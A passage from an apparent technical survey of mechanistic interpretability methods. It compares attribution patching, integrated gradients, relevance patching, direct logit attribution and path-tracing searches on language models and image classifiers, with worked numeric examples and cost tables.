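A gradient can miss a large effect. Suppose the output is min(*a*, 1), which rises with *a* up to 1 and then stays flat. On the original prompt *a* is 3, so the output is 1. On the counterfactual *a* is 0, so the output is 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at *a* = 3 is zero.

Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over the straight line between the two activations:

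$$\text{estimate} = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + t(a - a')}\, dt$$

Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives −1.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | min(0, 1) − min(3, 1) | −1 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the original | −3 × 0 | 0 |
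| Same formula, gradient at the counterfactual | −3 × 1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | −3 × 1/3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | −3 × 3/10 | −0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | −3 × 1/5 | −0.6 |

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a few evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first is on the slope, so the estimate is too small.

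Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to find which pixels or words in an input led to a network's prediction. They used the same function, written differently, to show why plain gradients fail. They recommended 20 to 300 gradient calculations and proved that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in the output.

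Inside a language model, the result depends on what else changes along the line:

- **One component at a time.** All other components start from their values on the original prompt. With enough points, the estimate matches activation patching. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports a correlation above 0.9995 with 32 points, on the transformer where attribution patching had failed.
- **One block at a time.** Components that don't feed into each other can share the same passes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this version with ten points to score autoencoder features. They found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated those in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.
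- **The whole input at once.** Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on each blend. Five blends were enough in their tests. This is the cheapest version, but every component changes along the way, so it doesn't measure the effect of patching one component alone.

Integrated gradients over the input can divide up an effect differently from activation patching. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that determines both a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting either the query or the key to zero lowers the product by 180. Integrated gradients over the input would assign 90 to each, which adds up to the input's total effect of 180, whereas plain gradients add up to 360.

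### Changing the backward pass

Some methods keep the three passes of attribution patching but change how the backward pass calculates gradients. One is *RelP*, short for relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). It treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant. At an activation function, such as the one inside an MLP block, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. Some newer models multiply two activations together inside their MLP blocks. RelP halves the gradient at these multiplications to avoid counting the same change twice.

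For min(*a*, 1), this rule replaces the slope of 0 with the ratio 1/3, so the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1. The estimate is exact here only because the counterfactual activation is zero. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.5, but the estimate would be −2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.83.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, also fixes the normalisation and halves the gradient at products. In addition, it flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that positions aren't scored as unimportant just because others hold the same information. GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together, so its scores should sometimes differ from those of single-component patching.

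Kramár and colleagues address a different problem, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only +0.1, and the component may drop out of the ranking. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate the scores, and average their absolute values. This adds 12 backward passes in GPT-2 small. To handle saturated attention, they also recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

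### Direct logit attribution

The logit difference is a sum with one term per component, and direct logit attribution uses each component's term as its score. With $u$ again for a token's row in the unembedding matrix, that is

$$\text{direct score}(c) = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot \text{output}_c$$

This takes one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt. An MLP block's score can be divided exactly among its neurons, because the block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation.

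The direct score leaves out everything a component does through later components. If a head's only role is to stop a later head from attending to one of the names, its direct score can be zero even though patching it would make the model answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains heads that act through other heads, so a ranking by direct scores would find only the end of that circuit. The last MLP block has no later components to act through, so the difference between its direct scores on the two prompts matches the effect of patching it, apart from a change in the normalisation's scale.

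### The proximity score

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes use a score that involves neither gradients nor a measure of the output. Suppose a vector $y$ in the residual stream is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that different components contributed. A contribution counts as important if it is close to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

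Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives shares that add up to one.

For example, let $z_1$ be (3, 0) and $z_2$ be (1, 2), so that $y$ is (4, 2) and has a length of 6. Each contribution is 3 away from the sum, so each has a proximity of 3 and a share of one half. But if only the second number affects the answer, the whole effect comes from $z_2$. The score doesn't reflect this because it compares each contribution only with the sum it enters.

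It also gives zero to any contribution that points away from the sum. If the two contributions were (5, 2) and (−1, 0), the second would be a distance of 7 from the sum and score zero, although removing it would change the result.

The score is fast to compute and works on any prompt. Ferrando and Voita needed about 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on activation patching. They also found that MLP blocks generally scored higher than attention heads, which they expected because they split each attention block into heads and source tokens but left each MLP block whole. Using one threshold for both is therefore risky.

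### Scoring an edge

The same methods can score the connection from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$. In activation patching, $v$ receives the sender's output from the counterfactual run, while every other component still receives the output from the original run. The model then recomputes $v$ and everything after it. The gradient version, edge attribution patching, is

$$\text{edge estimate} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

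where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts. The receiver's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so changing any of those outputs by the same amount has the same effect on the input. As Syed and colleagues show, one gradient therefore serves every edge that enters $v$.

If each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP blocks, and one for the logits. One backward pass gives all 445 gradients, and simple multiplications then give the 32,491 edge scores. Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the original prompt with its average over several blends of the two prompts.

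An edge score says little about any particular path. Suppose two earlier components change a sender's output by +3 and −2, for a total change of +1. The receiver then affects the measure in two ways, with gradients of +2 and −1.5, for a total of +0.5. The edge score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but four paths run through this edge:

| Way into the sender | Receiver's first route (+2) | Receiver's second route (−1.5) |
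|---|---|---|
| First component (+3) | +6 | −4.5 |
| Second component (−2) | −4 | +3 |

The four contributions add up to 0.5, so the edge looks unimportant even though one of its paths contributes 6. Activation patching doesn't solve this because it also replaces everything the sender passes to the receiver and measures everything the receiver goes on to affect. Separating the four contributions requires scoring whole paths.

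### The cost on GPT-2 small

The table gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts, or for one prompt if the method needs no counterfactual. Each component counts as a single unit across all token positions.

| Score | 156 heads and MLP blocks | 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 158 forward | 32,493 forward |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
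| Integrated gradients, whole input, 5 points | 6 forward, 5 backward | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| Integrated gradients, one at a time, 10 points | About 1,560 of each | About 325,000 of each |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 1 forward, but only for the 157 edges into the logits |
| Proximity score | 1 forward | 1 forward, on a graph of token positions |

There is little reason to rank components with integrated gradients one at a time, because activation patching gives the exact effect in a tenth of the forward passes. Applying integrated gradients to a whole block at a time would take about 240 forward and 240 backward passes for the 24 attention and MLP blocks. Patching 156 components individually would take fewer passes, but the block-by-block total stays the same even if each block contains thousands of features.

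### Which estimates best predict interventions

Early results for plain attribution patching were mixed. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared it with activation patching on edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. The attribution estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by activation patching, and were about twice as large as those effects. A year later, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching often missed important queries and keys in Pythia-12B, and that recalculating the attention weights recovered many of them.

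More recent methods mostly change the gradient or correct the estimate afterwards. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlation with activation patching in four of them.

| Model | Attention: plain gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: plain gradient | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
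| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP improved the MLP scores in all eight models without extra passes. It made less difference for attention, where it was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. Its correlations were much lower in Qwen2-7B, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

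In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors directly. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched component. Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. A multi-step version repeats the calculation at several points along the way. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

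| Model and task | Plain gradient | Correction, 1 step | Correction, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |

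The five-step correction and integrated gradients were usually the most accurate. A one-step correction can overshoot, as it did on Pythia-410M, and it wouldn't help with min(*a*, 1), whose gradient is zero at and around *a* = 3. GIM did worse than plain gradients on 12 of 13 tasks, but this counts less against it than it seems to, because GIM estimates joint changes.

Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to one head at a time. The errors on factual recall are surprisingly large, since this version should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows. Ten points may have been too few, or something in the set-up may have caused part of the error.

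The correction also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step and ten for five steps, while activation patching needs one forward pass per head. For a short list of heads, measuring the effects takes less compute than correcting the estimates. Zhang and Wang left out RelP because it scores units of a different size, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done better.

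*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses activation patching on a small sample of components to correct attribution patching's estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components. It uses its remaining measurements to patch the components with the highest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the highest estimates.

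Errors also recur across prompts for the same task, so we can measure them on a few prompts and use the results to correct averages over many others. On factual recall, this correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. These gains are for components patched one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that they don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

Plain gradients still work better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, its correlation with activation patching was 0.946. In π0.5, it predicted a large positive effect for a change to the direction in the instruction, but the measured effect was negative.

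Researchers have not settled on one replacement for the plain gradient. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Seth, Gosalia and colleagues recommend edge attribution patching with integrated gradients as the default. Their toolkit also includes a variant, *EAP-GP* (2025), that follows a curved path between the prompts to avoid flat regions but takes roughly twice the compute. Arora and colleagues use RelP's rules to calculate the gradients in their neuron scores. RelP is a reasonable first pass for ranking heads or MLP blocks because it takes no more compute than the plain gradient. Activation patching can then check the highest-scoring components.

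## Ranking whole paths back from the output

Edge scores can't separate the paths that share an edge, so several methods build paths one step at a time. Most start at the output, or at a feature inside the model, and score everything that feeds directly into it. They then discard weak candidates and repeat the step from each that remains. The methods differ in how they score an unfinished path and when they discard it, and these choices determine which strong paths they miss.

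### Greedy search through transcoder features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trace a transcoder feature in GPT-2 small back to the earlier features that activated it. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector $e$ determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and the decoder vector $d$ is what an active feature adds to the residual stream. If an earlier feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, its direct contribution to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

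$$\text{contribution}(i \to j) = z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

This follows from how transcoders work. Before its non-linear step, feature $j$ computes $e_j \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $x$ is the residual stream entering the MLP block. That stream is a sum of earlier outputs. A transcoder approximates each earlier MLP block's output as a sum of terms $z_i d_i$, so every earlier feature has its own term. The formula leaves out the constant and assumes that feature $j$ is active. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply by a layer-normalisation scale measured on the prompt.

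The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, the feature contributes 2. On a prompt where feature $i$ is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the dot product is still 0.5. The dot products therefore show what could activate a feature on any prompt, while the full contributions show what did so on this one. Contributions between autoencoder features on either side of an MLP block can't be separated this way, because the gradient through the block changes with the prompt.

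To extend the path, we need to know what activated feature $i$, counting only its effect on the original target. Let $f$ be the vector used to score the last step, which is the target's encoder vector at the start. After adding feature $i$ to the path, the search replaces $f$ with

$$f_{\text{new}} = (f \cdot d_i)\, e_i$$

The dot product of $f_{\text{new}}$ with any earlier output is that output's contribution to the target through feature $i$. If the path goes through an attention head instead, the new vector is $A\, W_{OV}^\top f$, where $A$ is the head's attention weight on the source token, treated as fixed.

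With $k$ for the number of paths to keep, the full search is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations. Start with one path that contains only the target feature.
2. For each current path, score all earlier transcoder features at the same token, all earlier attention heads with each of their source tokens, and the token's embedding.
3. Extend each path with its $k$ highest-scoring candidates.
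4. Pool the extended paths, keep the best $k$, and save a copy of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the paths reach the chosen length.
6. Merge all the saved paths into one graph.

With $k = 10$, each round after the first produces 100 extended paths and keeps 10. Far more candidates need scoring, because the transcoders have 24,576 features per layer. A feature in the ninth layer has 196,608 possible predecessors at its own token. But each score takes only a dot product, and inactive features score zero.

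Merging must not count the same contribution twice. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the target, 2 of it from B and 1 from C. The search saves the paths from B and C, which both go through A, but A's score in the graph should be 3, not 6. The merging step therefore counts each distinct stretch of path from the target only once. If B also contributes 0.5 to the target directly, that is a separate path, so B's total is 2.5.

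The published algorithm keeps the highest scores rather than the largest in absolute size, so it misses features that suppress the target.

### Tracing a feature without reading the prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their search on features whose meaning they didn't know. They tried to work out what activated each feature without reading any of the text, referring to tokens only by position. To interpret a first-layer feature, they multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the tokens that activate it most directly. For one feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

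One of their targets was feature 355 in layer 8, counting layers from zero. They chose a prompt where its activation was 11.91 at position 37, and the search found contributions from several positions.

| Position | What the trace found | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A layer-0 feature for "(" | Opening parenthesis |
| 35 | A layer-6 feature with strong weights from surname features in layer 0 | Surname |
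| 36 | A layer-0 feature for years such as 1971 | Year |
| 37 | Two layer-0 features for ";" and a layer-6 feature with strong weights from both | Semicolon |

This suggested a semicolon between two citations in parentheses. A second prompt also had a parenthesis, a year and a semicolon, along with a feature for words like "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The information about the year went through a different attention head, so the paths differed even though the text was of the same kind. When the researchers finally read the texts that most activated the feature they were studying, they found semicolons in citations, and the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

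Dunefsky and colleagues seem to have misidentified one token. The trace also found "P" at position 32 and "ck" at position 34, so position 35 must be the comma after "Poeck", not part of the name. The surname feature was apparently still active there. They did notice that they had never found a feature for the comma, and tested whether it mattered. Removing the comma from "(Leisman, 1976;" only lowered the activation from 12.5 to 12.1.

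The trace is a good demonstration, but the test was less blind than it sounds, because layer-0 features often reveal the exact token. In several other case studies, the researchers therefore did not look at which layer-0 features were active. One of these studied feature 479, which depended on many earlier tokens through attention heads. From its trace, they guessed that it responded to phrases about estimated quantities, but they reported that they had failed to identify it.

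The traces also explain a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks. Making this replacement in all the earlier layers reduced feature 355's activation on the Leisman examples from about 12 to 5. In the original model, feature 235's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the feature distinguished the two sentences much less clearly.

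### Setting a threshold for each edge

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes use a threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of paths. Their graph has two nodes for each token in each layer, representing the residual stream after attention and after the MLP block. The search starts with the final vector at the last position and calculates the proximity share of each term added to form it. It keeps each edge whose share exceeds the threshold, follows those edges back to their source nodes, and repeats until it reaches the embeddings.

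The node after an MLP block has only two incoming edges, one from the block and one from the residual stream before it. The node after attention has many more, one for each pair of head and source token, plus the residual stream, which makes 181 with 12 heads and 15 tokens. Ferrando and Voita first discard the contributions below the threshold and rescale the rest to sum to one. They then add up the shares of all heads that read from the same token and apply the threshold to each total. Their thresholds for IOI were 0.03 and 0.04.

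Because the search compares each edge only with others that enter the same node, it doesn't measure the strength of a whole path. Suppose the threshold is 0.04. The search keeps a path whose three edges each have a share of 0.05, although the product of those shares is only 0.000125. It cuts a path with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03, although their product is nearly 200 times larger. A researcher could rank the remaining paths by multiplying their shares, but that wouldn't recover the paths already cut.

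### Discarding features during the backward pass

Gradient attribution usually scores every feature first and applies a threshold afterwards. This gives some features credit for effects that pass through features the threshold removes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) avoids this by applying the threshold during the backward pass, a method called hierarchical attribution.

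The method uses autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLP blocks. If the attention patterns are held fixed, each active feature is then a weighted sum of earlier features. The backward pass visits the features in order from the output to the input. At each feature, it adds up the gradients arriving from later features and multiplies the total by the feature's activation. If the product is below the threshold, the pass sets the feature's gradient to zero, so nothing before that feature gets credit through it.

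Suppose a target receives 0.4 from feature A and 1.3 from feature B. An input feature E supplies all of A's contribution and 0.3 of B's. Another input feature, F, supplies the remaining 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the two methods give:

| Feature | Threshold applied afterwards | Hierarchical attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, discarded | 0.4, discarded |
| B | 1.3, kept | 1.3, kept |
| E | 0.7, kept | 0.3, discarded |
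| F | 1.0, kept | 1.0, kept |

The usual method keeps E mainly because of its effect through A, which is no longer in the graph. Ge and colleagues compared this method with hierarchical attribution on 20 IOI prompts, using 30 thresholds. Hierarchical attribution recovered more of the logit for the same number of features.

The scores of the input features add up to the part of the target that the graph accounts for. In the example, F accounts for 1.0 of the original 1.7, or 59%. This check needs no further runs of the model, but it uses the original activations, so it doesn't show what would happen if we removed the other features. Ge and colleagues remove all reconstruction errors before they start, because nobody can interpret them, so the total leaves out whatever those errors contributed. As in the transcoder search, their rule discards features with negative scores.

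Hierarchical attribution and some newer work with transcoders return a graph and don't score individual paths. For each prompt, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 features with the most total influence on the output, then looks for the smallest graph that retains 80% of the features' influence and 95% of the edges' influence. A feature with many weak paths therefore ranks the same as a feature with one strong path if their total influence is equal.

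### Sending a change along one path

Brunello and colleagues' method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), measures the effect of a path by recalculating only the components on it. Suppose a component computes the function $g$ and had input $x$ in the original run. If the previous component on the path changes its output by $\Delta$, this component's output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = g(x + \Delta) - g(x)$$

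The next component on the path receives its own original input plus $\Delta_{\text{next}}$, and so on up to the final residual stream. Inputs that reach these components by other routes keep their original values. The first $\Delta$ is the negative of the first component's output if the path is being removed, or the difference between that component's outputs on the two prompts if the path is being replaced with a counterfactual.

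For example, suppose a component computes min(*x*, 1) and its total input is 1.5, of which the embedding contributes 1. Removing the embedding's contribution lowers the input to 0.5 and the component's output from 1 to 0.5, a change of −0.5. If the next component triples its input, the change that reaches the final output is −1.5. A gradient at the original input would miss this effect, because min(*x*, 1) is flat at 1.5.

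To find paths worth scoring, IPE works backwards from the logits:

1. Take an unfinished path and list every component that could come before its earliest one.
2. Add each of these to the path in turn, and measure the effect of removing the new component's whole output from that path alone.
3. Keep the extended path if the effect reaches the threshold.
4. Set the path aside as complete if it has reached the embedding. Otherwise, return it to the list of unfinished paths.

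The measure can be the percentage change in the correct token's logit. When there is a counterfactual, Brunello and colleagues instead use a score that combines the rise in the counterfactual answer's probability with the fall in the original answer's probability.

Searching backwards from the output avoids having to score paths that don't yet reach it. Measuring the effects of such paths exactly would require running the rest of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating them with gradients, but this worked poorly in the early layers, where a forward search would start selecting paths. The backward search still has to recalculate the whole path each time it adds a component at the start, because the change travels forwards. The number of paths also grows exponentially as the threshold falls, so searching with a low threshold takes a lot of computation.

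Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, rank paths by how often they occur rather than by their strength. They first use activation patching to prune GPT-2 small into many circuits, each based on ten text samples. To find the paths for a skill such as induction, they count how often a path appears in the circuits for the original texts but not in those for two kinds of altered text. One alteration is meant to preserve the effects of other skills, and the other is meant to preserve what the model predicts from the last token alone. Removing the 325 to 622 paths they found for each skill almost always changed the model's answer, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The ranking can only include paths whose edges all survived the pruning.

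### How greedy search misses strong paths

In the transcoder search, an unfinished path's score is the sum of the scores of all its extensions, apart from constants and reconstruction errors. A high score can come from one strong path or many weak ones, and strong paths that cancel out can produce a low score. The following invented example has three connections into the same target.

| Connection | Total score | Paths through it | Strongest path | Keeping one connection | Keeping two |
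|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Ten paths of 0.5 | 0.5 | Kept | Kept |
| B | 2 | One path of 2 | 2 | Discarded | Kept |
| C | 0.5 | +6 and −5.5 | 6 | Discarded | Discarded |

A search that keeps only the highest-ranked connection chooses A and ends with a path of strength 0.5. It discards B, whose only path is four times as strong. Keeping two connections would retain B here, but not if there were a second connection like A. C ranks last, although it has the two strongest paths.

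A is the component that contributes most to the target, so choosing it is a mistake only if we want to know which single route matters most.

The other methods have related problems. IPE assumes that extending a path never increases its effect, which isn't true of C. Hierarchical attribution with a threshold of 1 would discard C too. Information flow routes can also lose a strong path because of one edge with a low share, even though they don't add up effects on the output.

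Before transcoders were introduced, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched for paths through a language model that fills in missing words, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. They started with only an input word and the output, then added one intermediate point in each layer, each time picking the point with the largest total influence over all paths through it and the points already chosen. This search can miss the strongest path. About 75% of the points on the chosen paths were connections that skip the attention heads, which suggests that attention weights alone give a poor picture of how information moves through the model.

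Ordinary backpropagation adds up the gradients from all the paths that leave a component. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) replaces this sum with a maximum, so the backward pass finds the single strongest path exactly. But this method uses the gradient at only one input, so it can miss effects where the model's response has flattened out.

### Contributions that add up to the output

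Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to whole paths. At each point on the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, it multiplies together the derivatives along the path. For a path through units with activations $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_L$, where $A_0$ is one number in the input and $A_L$ is the output, the contribution is

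$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\, \frac{dA_0}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$ is the sum of these products over all paths. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the output minus its value at the baseline, so the contributions of all paths add up to this difference. Similarly, the contributions of all paths through a neuron add up to the neuron's contribution.

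Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes $d = a + b - c$, where $c = ab$. Let *a* and *b* both be 1, with a baseline of zero, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Along the line from the baseline, *a* and *b* both equal $\alpha$. The direct path from *a* to *d* has a derivative of 1 everywhere, so it contributes 1. On the path through *c*, the derivative of *d* with respect to *c* is −1, and the derivative of *c* with respect to *a* is *b*, which equals $\alpha$. The contribution is therefore

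$$\int_0^1 (-1)\,\alpha\; d\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same calculation applies to *b*. We can compare these contributions with the effect of removing one path from the full network, or of adding one path to a network with all the others removed.

| Path | Contribution | Effect when removed alone | Effect when added alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* → *c* → *d* | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
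| *b* → *c* → *d* | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each effect is the output with the path minus the output without it. Removing either path through *c* makes the product *ab* zero and raises the output from 1 to 2, so each path has an effect of −1. This counts the product twice, so the effects add up to 0 instead of 1. If we add only one of these paths, the other factor is still zero, so the product is never counted and the effects add up to 2. The contributions divide the product equally between the two paths.

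An effect of −1 correctly describes what happens when we remove one path and leave the rest in place. But we can find how much of the output a circuit accounts for only by adding up its paths' contributions, not these effects. In this network, each path's contribution also equals the average effect of removing it, taken over every combination of the other paths being present or absent. Liu and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed in other networks.

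The same network can produce the cancellation described earlier. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the two paths from *a* contribute 1 and −1, so the total contribution of *a* is zero.

Lu and colleagues had already used an equivalent score for individual paths. Liu and colleagues proved that contributions add up correctly at every level, from paths to neurons to the whole network, and added an exact search for the strongest paths.

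### Finding the strongest paths exactly

Integrating the derivatives along the line makes the strongest paths harder to find, because each path's contribution is then a sum of many products, and a path may be strong at one point on the line and weak or negative at another. If we used the derivatives at only one point, this would be a standard problem. We could take logarithms to turn the product along a path into a sum, then use an efficient existing method to find the paths with the largest sums.

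Liu and colleagues' search avoids examining every path by calculating the most that any unfinished path could contribute. It first works backwards from the output. At each point $t$ on the line, it finds the largest absolute product of derivatives along any route from each unit to the output, $R(t)$. For an unfinished path that starts at the input and has a product of $v_t$ so far, including the weight of point $t$ in the integral, every possible completion satisfies

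$$|C_{\text{path}}| \le \sum_t |v_t|\, R(t)$$

The search then works as follows:

1. Put the input units in a queue, ordered by this upper limit.
2. Take the entry with the highest value.
3. If it is an unfinished path, replace it with all its one-step extensions. Give each unfinished extension its own upper limit, and each complete path its exact absolute contribution.
4. If it is a complete path, add it to the results. Stop after finding $k$ paths.
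5. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Extending a path can never raise its upper limit, so when a complete path reaches the front of the queue, no other entry can lead to a stronger one. This search runs from the input, but the same principle applies to searches from the output, such as the example with connections A, B and C. Exact limits in that example would be 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so the search would examine C first.

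For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran greedy searches on an image classifier with three hidden layers. To find all the strongest paths they wanted, a search that ranked edges had to list about 100 times that many paths, and one that ranked neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

Liu and colleagues' exact search took 11 minutes to find the strongest 100,000 paths in their 12-layer digit classifier, but it used up to 80 GB of memory. The search could also be slow if its upper limits are loose, because it would then examine many unnecessary paths. Language models are much harder to search, and they estimate that storing one table of derivatives between units in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Using larger units such as attention heads would leave fewer paths but make good upper limits harder to calculate. They tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the retina,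 but not on any language model.

### Active neurons that seem to do nothing

Liu and colleagues used their method to study a neuron in the first hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron was often active but sometimes had little effect on the output. On images of a 3, it contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Its paths to that score could all have been weak, or strong paths could have cancelled each other out.

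They calculated the contributions of all 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score and found that strong positive and negative paths almost cancelled. The positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a big effect on a different score. Adding up the paths through each neuron in the next layer hid much of this cancellation.

Cancellation was common in this network. For all the neurons in the first layer, Liu and colleagues compared the total size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, with the net contribution. The ratio of total to net was about three times higher for paths than for edges, and two more networks trained from different random starting points gave nearly the same results. For the original neuron, they also replaced all the positive paths at once with their baseline values, then did the same for all the negative paths. Each time, the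 output changed by about as much as expected from their contributions, which is good evidence that the cancelling effects are real and don't just come from how the method divides up the output.

The choice of baseline also has little effect on the results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with grey, white and average images instead of the black one, the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%.

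The claim that paths give a sparser description than neurons needs more caution, because it rests on percentages. In a network with three hidden layers, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half the output, compared with about 1% of the edges in a layer and nearly 10% of the neurons. But that network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is only about 13 neurons. The list of neurons is much shorter, even if the paths contain more detail.

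The retina model predicts how cells in a mouse's retina respond to films of natural scenes. Its two hidden layers have 16 channels each, which gives 256 paths to each output cell. Across 36 cells, the total size of the paths' contributions was typically about six times the net result, again because many cancelled. For one cell, three of the 256 paths were enough to closely reproduce which parts of the image it was responding to at a given moment. The model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, so these results are weaker evidence about real retinas than about the model.

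The tested model most similar to a language model was a vision transformer, which has attention heads but classifies images. Liu and colleagues examined pairs of heads in two different layers, without breaking the network down into complete paths. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little overall compared with paths through a head in only one. The two-head paths still had both positive and negative effects, and some effects changed sign between images of the same kind of object.

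No one has measured how common this cancellation is in language models, but the heads that oppose the right answer in IOI suggest that it occurs there too. A simple precaution is to add up a component's positive and negative edge scores separately before discarding it. If both totals are large, the component is worth examining even if its net score is near zero. This check takes almost no extra compute once the edge scores are available, but it may miss some cancellation, since edges revealed only part of it in the digit networks.

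## Following a path through attention

When a path goes through an attention head, it usually moves from one token to another. To explain that step, we need to know what the head copied and why it attended to the token it copied from. Most tracing methods deal only with the copying, which is the linear part.

### Credit with a fixed attention pattern

Let $s$ be the source token that the head reads from, and $t$ the destination token that it writes to. As in the transcoder search, $f$ is the vector that measures contributions to the target. If an earlier component added the vector $y$ to the residual stream at the source, Dunefsky and colleagues credit it with

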